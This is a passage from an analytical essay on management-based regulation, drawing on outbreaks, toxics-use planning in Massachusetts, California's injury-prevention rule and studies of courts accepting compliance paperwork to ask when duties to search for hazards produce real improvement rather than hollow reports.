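An audit could have stopped the plant, but the company had paid the auditor, who rated the plant "superior" in 2008. Peanut plants did not have to follow HACCP, and no law required the company to tell the FDA or the state about a positive test. Georgia soon required food manufacturers to report positive tests within 24 hours, and in 2011 Congress extended compulsory hazard analysis to most other food plants.

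A court later sentenced the company's chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison. The laboratory results helped show that the company had known what it was selling, and prosecutors would have had a harder case without them. A testing requirement would stop companies from avoiding such evidence by not testing, but this company did test. Someone outside the company needed to see the results while the food was still in the warehouse.

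Outsiders did see the problem at Boar's Head, which makes sliced meats. In 2024, liverwurst from its plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to older people and pregnant women. Sixty-one people fell ill and ten died. The 1996 rule required the plant to have a HACCP plan, and inspectors visited regularly. In the year before the plant stopped production, they recorded 69 violations, including mould, insects and blood on the floor. Federal reviewers had already warned in 2022 that conditions there could pose an "imminent threat" to health.

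The plant had to correct each violation individually. It would clean up, and inspectors would later find a similar problem. Nobody treated the accumulated reports as proof that the whole system had failed. The Consumer Federation of America had written nine years earlier that plants repeatedly failed to take effective corrective action and that FSIS struggled to decide when repeated violations justified a penalty. FSIS suspended operations at Jarratt at the end of July 2024, after the first deaths. Boar's Head traced the contamination to a process it used only for liverwurst, and closed the plant permanently that September.

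## Did compulsory planning cut toxic pollution?

During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws on toxic chemicals that required factories to plan how they could pollute less. Researchers can compare those factories with factories in other states, which had no such duty. They could not make a similar comparison for the 1996 meat rule, because it required nearly every plant in the country to analyse its hazards.

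### A plan that nobody has to follow

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to the town of Woburn, where many residents blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. The advocacy group MassPIRG looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out a wide range of chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed a planning law instead.

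The Act covers firms with at least ten employees, mostly manufacturers, that use large amounts of a listed chemical. *The Effect of Providing On-site Technical Assistance for Toxics Use Reduction* (Reibstein, 2006) lists the usual threshold as 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the firm makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way.

A factory that washes metal parts in 12,000 pounds of a toxic solvent each year must report annually to the state how much solvent it used and how much became waste, and pay a fee. Every two years it must also write a plan. Its managers trace the solvent through the factory, consult employees, list ways to use less of it and work out what each would cost or save. They might wash the parts with water and detergent, buy a sealed machine that recovers the vapour, or find that one washing step is unnecessary. A planner trained and certified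 by the state then signs the plan. The factory may carry out all, some or none of it. State engineers will visit and give confidential advice if a firm asks.

### Comparing plants in different states

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether planning laws worked by comparing the change in toxic releases at plants under such a law with the change at plants elsewhere. The data covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which large plants report how much of each listed chemical they release.

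States that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution. For example, their residents may care more about pollution and put pressure on factories directly. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the project behind the study, Stavins and Miller explain that the analysis accounted for differences in residents' environmental preferences, in other regulations and in the plants themselves.

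Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan. These plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of capturing it afterwards. A factory can meet an emission limit by fitting a filter, but a planning law requires it to look for ways to avoid the waste. The increase in source reduction therefore suggests that planning itself had an effect, although plants that have just written a plan may also be better at reporting such changes.

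The size of the effect is less clear. Coglianese and Nash report an early version of the analysis, in which the extra reduction averaged nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. A few very large plants can raise such an average. In 1999, 50 of the roughly 21,000 plants on the register accounted for 31% of all releases.

Later accounts put the effect at about 30% but describe it in two ways. Stavins and Miller write that plants under planning laws cut their releases by 30% more than other plants did. Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, associate the laws with a decline of roughly 30%. Suppose a plant with no duty to plan cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds to 80,000. A similar plant under a planning law would end at 74,000 pounds if it cut 30% more, but at 56,000 if its releases were 30% lower than they would have been without the law. Even the smaller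 effect is considerable for a law that doesn't require plants to reduce their releases.

The laws also required plants to file public reports on their progress, so the study measures the combined effect of planning and publicity. Chicken plants reduced salmonella when the government merely threatened to publish their results, and factories may have responded to publicity similarly. Stavins and Miller suggest that the reports could also help by making it easier to compare plants in the same industry.

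*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut the average plant's releases by 11 to 15%, a smaller reduction than Bennear estimated. It covered a different mix of measures, including technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, so its figure is not a direct check on Bennear's.

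Bui and Kapon were especially concerned that a researcher might wrongly credit a state programme with reductions that plants made by installing equipment to comply with the Clean Air Act. That Act regulates chemicals that make up about half of the register's releases by weight. When Bui and Kapon analysed the chemicals separately, they found that technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that no conventional pollution rule covered.

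They also found that knowledge spread within industries to plants in other states. If knowledge from planning spread the same way, some of Bennear's comparison plants improved because of laws in other states, and the estimate understates the laws' effect.

### Chemicals that disappear from the records

Both studies rely on what plants report about themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that studies its process may discover a leak it had never counted, which raises its reported releases. But if a plant expects nobody to check, it can report lower releases without changing anything else.

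Reporting thresholds can also make reductions look larger than they are. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first chemical and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has fallen just below the threshold. Its reported total drops from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, the true total is 995.

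Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that gaps of this kind may account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. The state asks plants why they have stopped reporting a chemical, but only about a third answer, so Bennear predicted the other plants' reasons, partly from how close they had been to the threshold. The 40% is a worst case, because it assumes that a plant below the threshold indefinitely goes on releasing the last amount it reported.

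Plants in every state can fall below the national register's thresholds, so some of the error cancels out when researchers compare states, and the false share of the difference between them need not be 40%. But in a state with a planning law, a plant that falls below the threshold may also avoid the plan and the fee. If plants fell below the thresholds more often in the 14 states than elsewhere, Bennear's comparison overstates the laws' effect.

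A firm can also fall below a threshold by making a real improvement. Massey (2011), in *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, describes a Massachusetts metal-products firm that bought sealed cleaning machines and cut its use of trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, from more than 10 tons a year to less than one.

In a total measured in pounds, a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent poison, much as a carcass with a few bacteria counted the same as one with thousands under the salmonella standard. According to Massey, MassPIRG examined the Massachusetts data in 2001 and argued that firms had made too little progress on the most toxic chemicals. The Environmental League of Massachusetts looked at carcinogens the same year and found that firms were using less of them.

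### Massachusetts before and after the law

The state's own totals look impressive. The table shows Massey's figures for the industries and chemicals that the Act covered throughout each period.

| Period | Measure | Fall, adjusted for production | Fall, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2005 | Chemical use | 40% | 35% |
| 1990–2005 | Releases at the plant | 91% | 90% |
| 2000–2008 | Chemical use | 20% | 37% |
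| 2000–2008 | Releases at the plant | 52% | 62% |

The adjusted figures account for changes in how much the factories produced. If a factory doubles its output but uses the same amount of solvent, the adjusted figure falls by 50%, because the factory used half as much solvent per product. Massachusetts factories' output fell between 2000 and 2008, so the unadjusted figures for those years overstate the improvement.

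The result also depends on which firms and chemicals are counted. Reibstein reports that total chemical use by firms under the Act hardly changed, from 1.22 billion pounds in 1990 to 1.2 billion in 2003. Over those years the state added chemicals to its list, different firms came under the Act, and most firms increased production.

Neither set of totals shows what planning achieved, because pollution was falling anyway. Releases reported to the national register fell by more than 45% after the register began in 1986, although most states had no planning law. Massachusetts firms also had other reasons to change. Some told Massey that they had used less lead to comply with European Union rules on electronics, and others replaced old cleaning equipment once better machines became available in the late 1990s. The 91% fall in releases is particularly weak evidence for planning, since a factory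 can cut its releases with a filter and still use as much of the chemical as before.

Reibstein, who worked for the state office that sends engineers to firms, tried to measure the effect of these visits. On average, firms reduced their chemical use by 9.4% more after a visit than before it. But firms had to ask for a visit, and those that asked may already have decided to change. Reibstein therefore also compared them with firms that were visited only later. The visited firms made far greater reductions in the year of the visit and the year after. This comparison is better, though a firm may well ask for help in the year it intends to change.

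### What firms said about planning

In 2008 the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, the state body where Massey worked, commissioned a survey of all 561 firms that had filed a report for 2006, and 196 replied. The benefits they mentioned most were more management attention to environmental practices (55%), better health and safety for workers (51%) and financial savings (41%). Firms that liked the programme may have been more willing to answer, but the survey was anonymous and many of the answers were critical.

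Most of the changes were fairly ordinary. The most common was better operation and maintenance, which 63% of firms said they used often. Only 39% had invested in equipment or buildings as a result, and about three quarters of those investments cost less than $100,000. At one factory, workers who handled drums of caustic solution suggested switching to a bulk tank. The factory no longer has to move about 2,500 drums a year, and it saves $70,000 annually on raw materials.

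Some ideas failed. A galvanising firm tried zinc with less lead, but the coating was so poor that the firm went back to its old material. Overall, 62% of firms had met technical obstacles, 55% said costs were too high, and 49% worried about the quality of their products. One chemical seller objected that the programme "essentially reduces our business".

Planning also became less useful with repetition. Seventy per cent of respondents always or usually found new options when they wrote their first plan, but later plans turned up fewer. In a 1997 survey, 67% of firms reported savings, compared with 41% in 2008. Massey thinks many firms had already made the easiest changes.

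O'Rourke and Lee, whose work Massey summarises, warned in 2004 that the programme could plateau. The firms willing to innovate would have done so, and the rest would keep submitting plans without acting on them. Massachusetts responded in part by amending the Act in 2006. Firms can now, in some circumstances, plan how to save water or energy instead of repeating the same study of chemicals.

### Savings that nobody had looked for

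A plan could reduce pollution even if nobody has to follow it. The usual explanation is that the study reveals savings that managers had never looked for. Coglianese and Nash point out that looking for them costs money, so a sensible manager may not bother even if the savings exist.

Suppose a study of a factory's chemicals costs $10,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a change that would save the factory $30,000. The expected saving is $7,500, less than the study costs, so the manager doesn't commission it. Now suppose a law requires 100 such factories to do the study. They spend $1 million, and 25 of them find the change. Those 25 make the change voluntarily, because the study is already paid for and the change saves them money. Together they save $750,000.

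The law has cost the factories $250,000 overall, but it has reduced pollution. If each change prevents $40,000 of harm to the public, the total benefit is $1 million, four times the net cost. The state did not have to know which 25 factories could improve or order any of them to improve.

If the change instead costs a factory $5,000 more than it saves, it would still be worth making because it prevents $40,000 of harm. But the factory can describe the change accurately in its plan, have a certified planner sign it, and then do nothing. A better study would not help, because the factory already knows what to do and has no financial reason to do it.

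Stavins and Miller also conclude, in their economic analysis, that plants that would find it expensive to cut pollution do not cut more just because they have planned. They see this as partly an advantage, since the reductions happen where they are cheapest. That is reasonable if a pound of pollution does the same harm wherever a plant releases it, but it does little for people who live beside a factory with no cheap way to cut.

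Planning can still help with a hazard that is unprofitable to fix if something else forces the firm to act. One Massachusetts manufacturer of audio and video equipment had to remove lead from its products to comply with the European rules, and it used its planning process to work out how. A respondent to Massey's survey also said that further regulatory pressure matters more after the first two plans. When fixing a hazard saves no money, a duty to search probably needs a duty to fix, a penalty or public pressure alongside it.

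Even in Massachusetts, savings may not be the only reason firms cut their use of toxic chemicals. Industry had accepted the Act to avoid chemical bans, and some firms may have made cuts because they feared the legislature would consider bans again.

### Planning for chemical accidents

Federal law goes further for factories that could have a catastrophic chemical accident. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical plants had more than a dozen accidents during the 1980s that could have ended as badly, and in 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to reduce the risk. Section 112(r) of the act requires these plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write a plan to prevent one. They must also carry out the plan, which Massachusetts does not require of its factories.

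This kind of rule is well suited to preventing accidents. Accidents often result from several things going wrong together, so a regulator can't easily prevent them by requiring one piece of equipment. A limit on the number of accidents wouldn't help much either, because the most serious ones are so rare.

That rarity makes the rule hard to evaluate. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis by Paul Kleindorfer of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. There was fewer than one accident for every seven facilities, so most managers could not tell from their own record whether their plan was any good. Kleindorfer found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all had important effects on accident and injury rates. The finding helps to show which plants are likely to have accidents, but not how many accidents the planning rule prevented. The rule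 applied nationally, so there were no states without it to use as a comparison.

The costs are easier to see. At a Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash organised on these policies, one participant guessed that the paperwork took managers close to 100,000 hours a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Nobody has shown that the rule has prevented a disaster like Bhopal, though preventing just one would justify that expense many times over.

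### Why planning was not enough for metal finishers

The EPA's voluntary programme for metal finishers achieved much less. Many of its members' improvements came before it started, and Jason Scott Johnston, who studied it, concluded that its own effect was limited at best. The programme did spread information about preventing pollution, but only a small share of the industry joined.

Johnston's work also suggests that firms joined because they hoped a voluntary programme would prevent the tougher rules that the EPA had proposed in 1995 for water pollution from metal finishing. Such a programme could even increase pollution if it replaces a stricter rule that would have worked.

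A study of planning required by customers fits the hidden-savings explanation better. Large manufacturers such as Ford require their suppliers to adopt an environmental management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and reducing environmental harm. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 factories and compared those that had adopted a system because a customer required it with those that had neither a system nor such a customer. Managers in the first group reported greater improvements in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, all of which can save a factory money. They did not report greater improvements in emissions to air and water, which conventional rules already covered. These are managers' own accounts, which are weaker evidence than measurements of pollution would be.

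Coglianese and Nash conclude that planning requirements can reduce pollution and should be used more, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the "mainstay" of environmental protection. Many participants at their conference thought that the biggest improvements require major investment or a different way of doing business, and that few firms would choose either just because they had written a plan. No participant wanted to replace conventional regulation with planning. Several thought that planning works only, or works best, when firms face a credible threat of stricter rules.

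## Did compulsory safety programmes reduce injuries at work?

In July 1991 California began requiring every employer to look for hazards at work. Employers have to correct the hazards they find, and an inspector can fine them if they don't, whereas Massachusetts factories may ignore their own plans for toxic chemicals.

Each employer must write and carry out an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. A model version, *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, lists eight elements: responsibility, compliance, communication, hazard assessment, accident investigation, hazard correction, training and recordkeeping. In an imaginary furniture workshop with 40 workers, the owner puts one manager in charge. She inspects the workshop on a regular schedule and whenever the firm brings in a new machine, and writes down what she finds. If a saw has no guard, she must get one fitted sooner than she replaces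 a flickering light. If someone gets hurt, she must find out why. She also trains new staff, gives workers a way to report hazards without fear of punishment, and keeps her records for at least a year.

This is management-based regulation, but ordinary safety standards still apply. An inspector who sees the unguarded saw can cite the owner both for the saw and for the programme that missed it.

The written rule is strict. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors that an employer has no working programme if any of seven required elements is missing from the document or from practice. If that employer commits a serious violation, it also loses the reductions in the fine for good faith and a clean record.

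### How RAND tested the rule

The main study of the rule is *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), which Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It concentrates on manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, and leaves out construction and farming, two of the most dangerous industries, largely because their injury data are poor.

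Mendeloff and colleagues first compared deaths at work in California before and after 1991 with deaths in other states, and found no relative improvement. They gave this result little weight because many other things affect a state's death rate. California had also required some elements of a safety programme before 1991, so the new rule was a smaller change than it appears. But the rule covers every workplace, including those never inspected, so the result makes a very large effect on deaths unlikely.

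The rest of the study covers only workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected, because nobody knew whether the others were complying. If the rule prevents injuries, workplaces that break it should have worse injury records before inspection than those that follow it, and their records should improve once a citation has made them comply. Mendeloff and colleagues checked for both patterns in three sets of injury data.

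One data set came from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and contained yearly injury totals, mostly from workplaces with at least 40 employees. Another contained the reports that employers must send to the state's workers' compensation system after an injury. The third came from insurers and covered firms with a single site. It used a rating that raises a firm's premium if its past claims are high for its industry.

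The table separates employers whose only fault was lacking a proper written programme from those that failed in a specific duty, such as surveying hazards, investigating injuries or training workers.

| Injury data | Record before the inspection | Change after the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly totals collected by OSHA | Worse than average for a failure in a specific duty, better for a missing document | Injuries fell by more than 20% over two years for a specific duty, with no comparable fall for a missing document |
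| Reports to the workers' compensation system | No significant difference | No effect found |
| Insurers' ratings of single-site firms | Same pattern as in the OSHA totals | Not tested, because the rating covers three years of claims and changes slowly |

At a plant with 100 workers and five injuries a year, a fall of more than 20% would mean at least one fewer injury each year. The clearest results were for training. Employers cited for failing to train their workers had worse records before the citation and improved afterwards.

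Employers without a written programme had better safety records than employers that had not broken the rule. Most employers without a programme ran small, non-union workplaces that an inspector was visiting for the first time. A careful owner with six employees may know every hazard in the building without having written any of them down. Lacking a written programme was therefore a poor sign of danger, and making owners write one did not noticeably reduce injuries.

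The compensation data are a reason for caution about the 20% figure, because they were supposed to record the same kind of event but showed no effect. Employers faced no penalty for failing to send in these reports, and many didn't send them, so gaps in the data could have hidden a real improvement. Still, only one of the two datasets that could have shown an improvement did. Mendeloff, quoted in ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012), called the effects "real, but not very large".

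### Would the cited employers have improved anyway?

Injury numbers go up and down by chance, and inspections are more likely in a bad year. Suppose a warehouse normally has 10 injuries a year but has 14 one year. One of the accidents leads to an inspection, and the inspector cites the employer for poor training. The next year the warehouse is back to 10. Injuries have fallen by 29%, and the citation appears to have caused the drop even if the employer changed nothing.

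Mendeloff and colleagues took several precautions against this mistake. They left out the year of the inspection and compared the year before it with later years. They also compared the cited workplaces with others that Cal/OSHA had inspected, to avoid crediting the rule with the ordinary effect of an inspection. Finally, they analysed accident investigations separately from other inspections, and found that injuries fell after a citation for a specific duty in both groups. A run of bad luck before the visit would be unlikely to explain both declines.

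These precautions don't remove the problem completely. Employers that had failed to train workers or investigate accidents started with worse injury records, so they had more room to improve. An inspector who discovers that nobody has trained the night shift has probably talked to the workers and looked around carefully, and may also have found dangerous machines. Repairing those machines would then account for some of the improvement. Employers also report their own injuries, and a manager who has just paid a fine may be less willing to record them.

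Inspectors also visited and cited employers with no written programme, but injuries at those workplaces did not fall in the same way. This suggests that a citation alone isn't enough, although these employers had better records and so less room to improve. Randomised inspections in California cut injuries by 9%. Randomisation avoids the problem of bad years, but it cannot separate the effect of the programme rule from that of the rest of the inspection.

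Employers most likely had fewer injuries when they were required to train workers and deal with hazards. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and 20% may well be too high.

### Inspectors who asked only for the document

Even if the 20% figure is right, it applied to very few workplaces. Out of every 1,000 inspections, about 250 led to a citation under the programme rule. In 200 of these, the inspector cited only the requirement to have a written programme. In the other 50, the inspector cited a failure to do the work the rule required.

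Cal/OSHA inspected between 8,000 and 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces a year. If 5% of those inspections ended with a citation for a specific duty, 400 to 500 workplaces were cited for one each year. A 20% fall in injuries at so few workplaces would be too small to see in the state's totals.

Other employers may also have failed to train their workers or survey their hazards, despite the low number of such citations. Cal/OSHA's leaders told the researchers that inspectors often asked only to see the written programme. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that the researchers asked how many other firms had problems that inspectors missed. The study would have counted any such firms as compliant, making it harder to detect a difference between employers that followed the rule and those that didn't.

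An employer also had little financial reason to comply before an inspector came. Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012) gives the median penalty as $140, while ISHN gives an average of $125. It adds that an employer's chance of being inspected in any year had fallen by almost half since 1991. At the study's inspection rate, an employer could expect a visit once every 70 to 90 years. With a 1.4% chance of a $140 fine, the expected cost was about $2 a year, less than the cost of preparing a proper programme. Employers could also lose discounts on other fines, which made the cost somewhat higher, but only if an inspector also found a serious violation.

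The results are what one would expect from such a small penalty. Once inspectors had cited a workplace, they were much less likely to find another programme violation there. But after nearly 20 years, inspectors visiting a workplace for the first time still found the written programme, the easiest part of the requirement, missing about as often as in the early 1990s.

After the study came out, a former chief of Cal/OSHA defended the rule and said that deeper checks depend on resources, according to Insurance Journal. An inspector can read a document in a few minutes, but to find out whether the training it describes took place, the inspector has to interview workers, perhaps through an interpreter and away from their supervisor.

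Craig, a safety consultant, argues in *The True Value of Injury and Illness Prevention Programs* that RAND was wrong to judge the rule by its enforcement, because a programme is valuable only when managers and workers believe in it. That may be true of a good programme, but a legal duty also has to work on managers who don't believe in the programme. Craig describes some employers who, with an inspector already in the building, call an insurance broker, who prints off a standard programme and backdates it to the start of the policy. Craig offers no evidence of how common this is.

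### Thirty years later

The problem continued after the study. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) examined 60 of Cal/OSHA's case files from mid-2019 to mid-2024, including 15 inspections that followed a complaint. In seven of the 15, the inspector cited no violation of the programme rule, and the file contained no complete evaluation of the employer's programme. In three, the inspector interviewed only one person, who in two cases was a manager.

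One file concerned a worker's death. It included the employer's written programme but no evidence that the inspector had assessed it, although the inspector had noted that employees commonly operated equipment unsafely. Cal/OSHA did not cite the employer under the programme rule. A few months later, another worker died at another of the employer's sites, and Cal/OSHA then cited the employer under that rule.

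Some district managers told the auditor that inspectors do assess programmes but don't write it down, and one considered checklists a paperwork burden. Fifteen complaint files are too few to establish how often the assessment really was missing. The wider figures, however, suggest little change. Inspectors found a programme violation in 34% of the inspections that ended in a citation. Since about two thirds of all inspections ended in a fine, that is perhaps 23% of the total, close to the 25% in RAND's study.

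Cal/OSHA was also understaffed, with 32% of its posts vacant in the 2023–24 financial year. It answered 82% of valid complaints that year with a letter asking the employer to investigate the problem and report back. The letter in effect gives the employer a small duty to look for hazards, but only after a complaint. The auditor reviewed how employers had responded in 24 cases and found that Cal/OSHA had closed 15 of them without good evidence that the employer had dealt with every hazard. One complaint was that outdoor drinking-water containers on a chicken ranch were full of dirt and bird droppings. The employer denied it and sent two photographs of what appeared to be indoor containers.

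Cal/OSHA has since rewritten its instructions to inspectors. By July 2026 they had to record whether a programme works in practice as well as whether it exists. The California State Auditor accepted that the agency had fully carried out this recommendation. Cal/OSHA had not yet begun the regular audits of case files that would show whether inspectors follow the new instructions.

### Safety committees in Pennsylvania

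Since 1994, Pennsylvania has run a voluntary programme that gives firms a 5% discount on their workers' compensation insurance if they set up a certified safety committee of managers and workers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that larger firms, firms in dangerous industries and firms that already had many injuries were more likely to join.

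A simple comparison of members with everyone else would therefore have been misleading. Liu and colleagues estimated each firm's probability of joining from characteristics such as its size and injury record, then compared each member with a non-member that had been about equally likely to join. Injuries fell no faster at the member firms than at the matched non-members.

State auditors had visited some of the member firms, so the researchers could also see which ones were following the programme's requirements. Injury rates fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied badly, and the improvement came at firms that had trained their committee members as required. So many firms had neglected this and other requirements that the programme as a whole had no detectable effect.

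In an earlier version of the study, published in 2008, Liu and colleagues concluded that carrying out the programme probably does prevent injuries. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that joining achieved nothing. Members were matched with comparable non-members, but those that trained their committees were not matched with comparable members that didn't. Firms that do the training probably take other precautions too.

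The discount itself did little to encourage training. A firm that pays $100,000 a year for insurance saves $5,000 by having a certified committee. If the state rarely checks, the firm gets the same discount even if the committee members can't recognise a hazard and only meet once a month to sign the minutes.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a more recent study, found much the same pattern. Enrolment had only a weak and inconsistent connection with injury rates, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that kept someone off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. Some of that reduction may come from how firms handle claims. If a worker with a back injury does desk work for a week instead of staying at home, the injury isn't included in that count, even though it is just as serious.

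### Risk assessment in Norway and the European Union

European governments rely on this kind of duty more than American ones do. A 1989 EU directive requires employers in every member state to assess the risks to their workers, guard against those risks and train staff. It covers offices and shops as well as factories.

Nobody has convincingly measured the directive's effect on injuries, and doing so would be difficult. All the member states had to adopt the duty at roughly the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. Over the same years, many Europeans moved from factory jobs to safer office work, which would have reduced injuries even without the directive.

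It is easier to find out whether employers say they comply than whether compliance reduces injuries. In a 2014 survey by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, 76% of workplaces with five or more employees said they carried out regular risk assessments. Among those that did not, 83% said they already knew the hazards and 80% said they had no major problems. Employers in small offices may be right about this, but an employer who had never checked for hazards could give the same answers.

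Norway went further and regulated how a firm organises its search. It first used this approach, called internal control, in the offshore oil industry, and extended it to most employers on land in 1992. A firm has to set safety goals, map its hazards, plan how to reduce them and check that its system works. Inspectors can then examine the system instead of looking for each hazard themselves. In *Systematic occupational health and safety work in Norway* (2003), Saksvik, Torvatn and Nytrø reviewed the first ten years and found that many firms, especially small ones, had been slow to put the system into practice.

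*The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) reviewed research on both compulsory and voluntary systems. Most of the studies had favourable results, some found no effect, and none found that a system made things worse. But the reviewers declined to recommend for or against the systems, because there were few good studies and these varied widely in the systems they examined and the methods they used. They added that this was a judgement on the evidence and did not mean that the systems fail.

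Later reviews have not settled the question, partly because they address different ones. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* covers 17 publications from Europe, five of them Norwegian, but it examines the effects of inspections rather than of the duty to assess risks. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* compares many kinds of measure and finds the best results for engineering controls, which make the equipment or workplace safer. A risk assessment can protect workers only indirectly, for example by leading an employer to fit a guard to a saw.

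When British inspectors find a dangerous machine, the employer has to repair it and explain why the firm missed the fault in its own risk assessment, or why nobody acted on it. Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that California do the same. They thought the benefits might last longer than those of an ordinary inspection, which usually fade after a year or two, but they had no data to confirm it. Each visit would take longer, so Cal/OSHA would have to inspect fewer workplaces or hire more inspectors.

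## Why do some search duties produce only paperwork?

California's inspectors often asked employers only for their written safety programme. An employer who expects this has a reason to write a programme but not to look for hazards. Search duties in other industries can fail in the same way.

### The cost of a hollow report

In the earlier example, a firm's product may contain a hazard. A proper search costs the firm 3.9 on average, and not looking costs 0.5. If a law requires the firm to search and file a report, the firm can do the work or pay a consultant 0.2 for a hollow report, which describes a search nobody made. A hollow report leaves any hazard in the product, so the firm still expects to pay 0.5 for it, for a total of 0.7.

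If inspectors check only that a report exists, a firm can pass with a hollow one. When they visit one firm in ten, a firm will buy a hollow report if the fine for having none is above 2, but it won't search, however large the fine. Society ends up slightly worse off than without the law, because the expected harm is still 10 and the firm has wasted 0.2 on the report.

The firm will search properly only if it expects to pay more than 3.9 − 0.7 = 3.2 in penalties for a hollow report. The size of the fine needed depends on how well inspectors can distinguish a hollow report from one based on a proper search. The table assumes that inspectors still visit one firm in ten.

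| What the inspector does | Hollow reports caught | Real searches mistaken for hollow ones | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats some of the tests | 90% | None | 36 |
| Reads the report closely | 50% | None | 64 |
| Reads the report closely but makes mistakes | 50% | 30% | 160 |
| Checks that a report exists | None | None | No fine is enough |

Mistakes put even firms that search honestly at risk of a fine, which removes much of their reason to be honest. A fine of 160 is more than the whole harm the hazard would cause.

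### How courts came to accept paperwork

Judges have the same difficulty as inspectors when a company offers its own policies as evidence that it obeyed the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in American discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as an equal opportunity office, a grievance procedure or a policy against harassment. Some of the offices had no authority to change anything. Employment lawyers assured their clients that these structures would protect them, and made the same argument in court. Many judges had led organisations or represented large ones, and they came to agree, although no statute required any of the structures. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's idea of compliance came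 from the employers it regulated.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge treated it as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. They found that deference became more common over time.

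For example, in *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy directed her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court accepted that the policy sent her to the alleged harasser but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

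*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that, in the same 1,024 opinions, a policy that the judge accepted without scrutiny helped the employer almost as much as one that the judge had examined and found adequate. Each policy accepted without scrutiny cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, and each one approved after examination cut them by about 70%. Judges accepted nearly twice as many policies without scrutiny as they approved after examining them.

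Krieger and colleagues cannot rule out that some judges had already decided for the employer and mentioned the policy only to justify the decision. But the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often. The court records don't show how many of the unexamined policies were bad. For that, Krieger and colleagues rely on other research, which found that more women and minorities became managers where employers had to answer for specific goals, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect.

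*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) pointed out that American environmental, securities and health care laws, like discrimination law, reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance system. A company can easily imitate the outward signs of such a system, and courts find it hard to judge whether one works, especially after something has gone wrong. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, an offence did not by itself prove that the company's programme was ineffective. That was reasonable, since no programme catches everything, but it meant that courts could not rely on the most obvious sign that a programme didn't work.

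Krawiec expects this to do two kinds of damage. A company that profits from breaking the law can buy protection cheaply and carry on. An honest company has to keep adding compliance work it may not need, because a court may treat it harshly for having less than its competitors. The same objection applies to the reduced penalties that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies that monitor their staff, since these work only if a court can recognise real monitoring.

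The firm with the hazard would respond as Krawiec predicts. Suppose courts halve what it has to pay for the hazard if it can produce a report. With a hollow report, the firm pays 0.2 for the report and 0.25 for the hazard, a total of 0.45. Doing nothing costs 0.5, so the firm buys the report even if no law requires one. A real search gets cheaper too, but its total cost of 2.7 is still six times that of the hollow report.

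Formal systems can also help a company that wants to comply, and Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere. For *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Businesses with more of the formal elements of a compliance system tended to manage compliance better in practice, although managers' commitment and the resources available also mattered. The businesses reported on themselves, so the results may be too favorable. Although the survey is a good reason to encourage compliance systems, it is weak support for reducing a company's penalty just because it has one.

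### Plants that promised to police themselves

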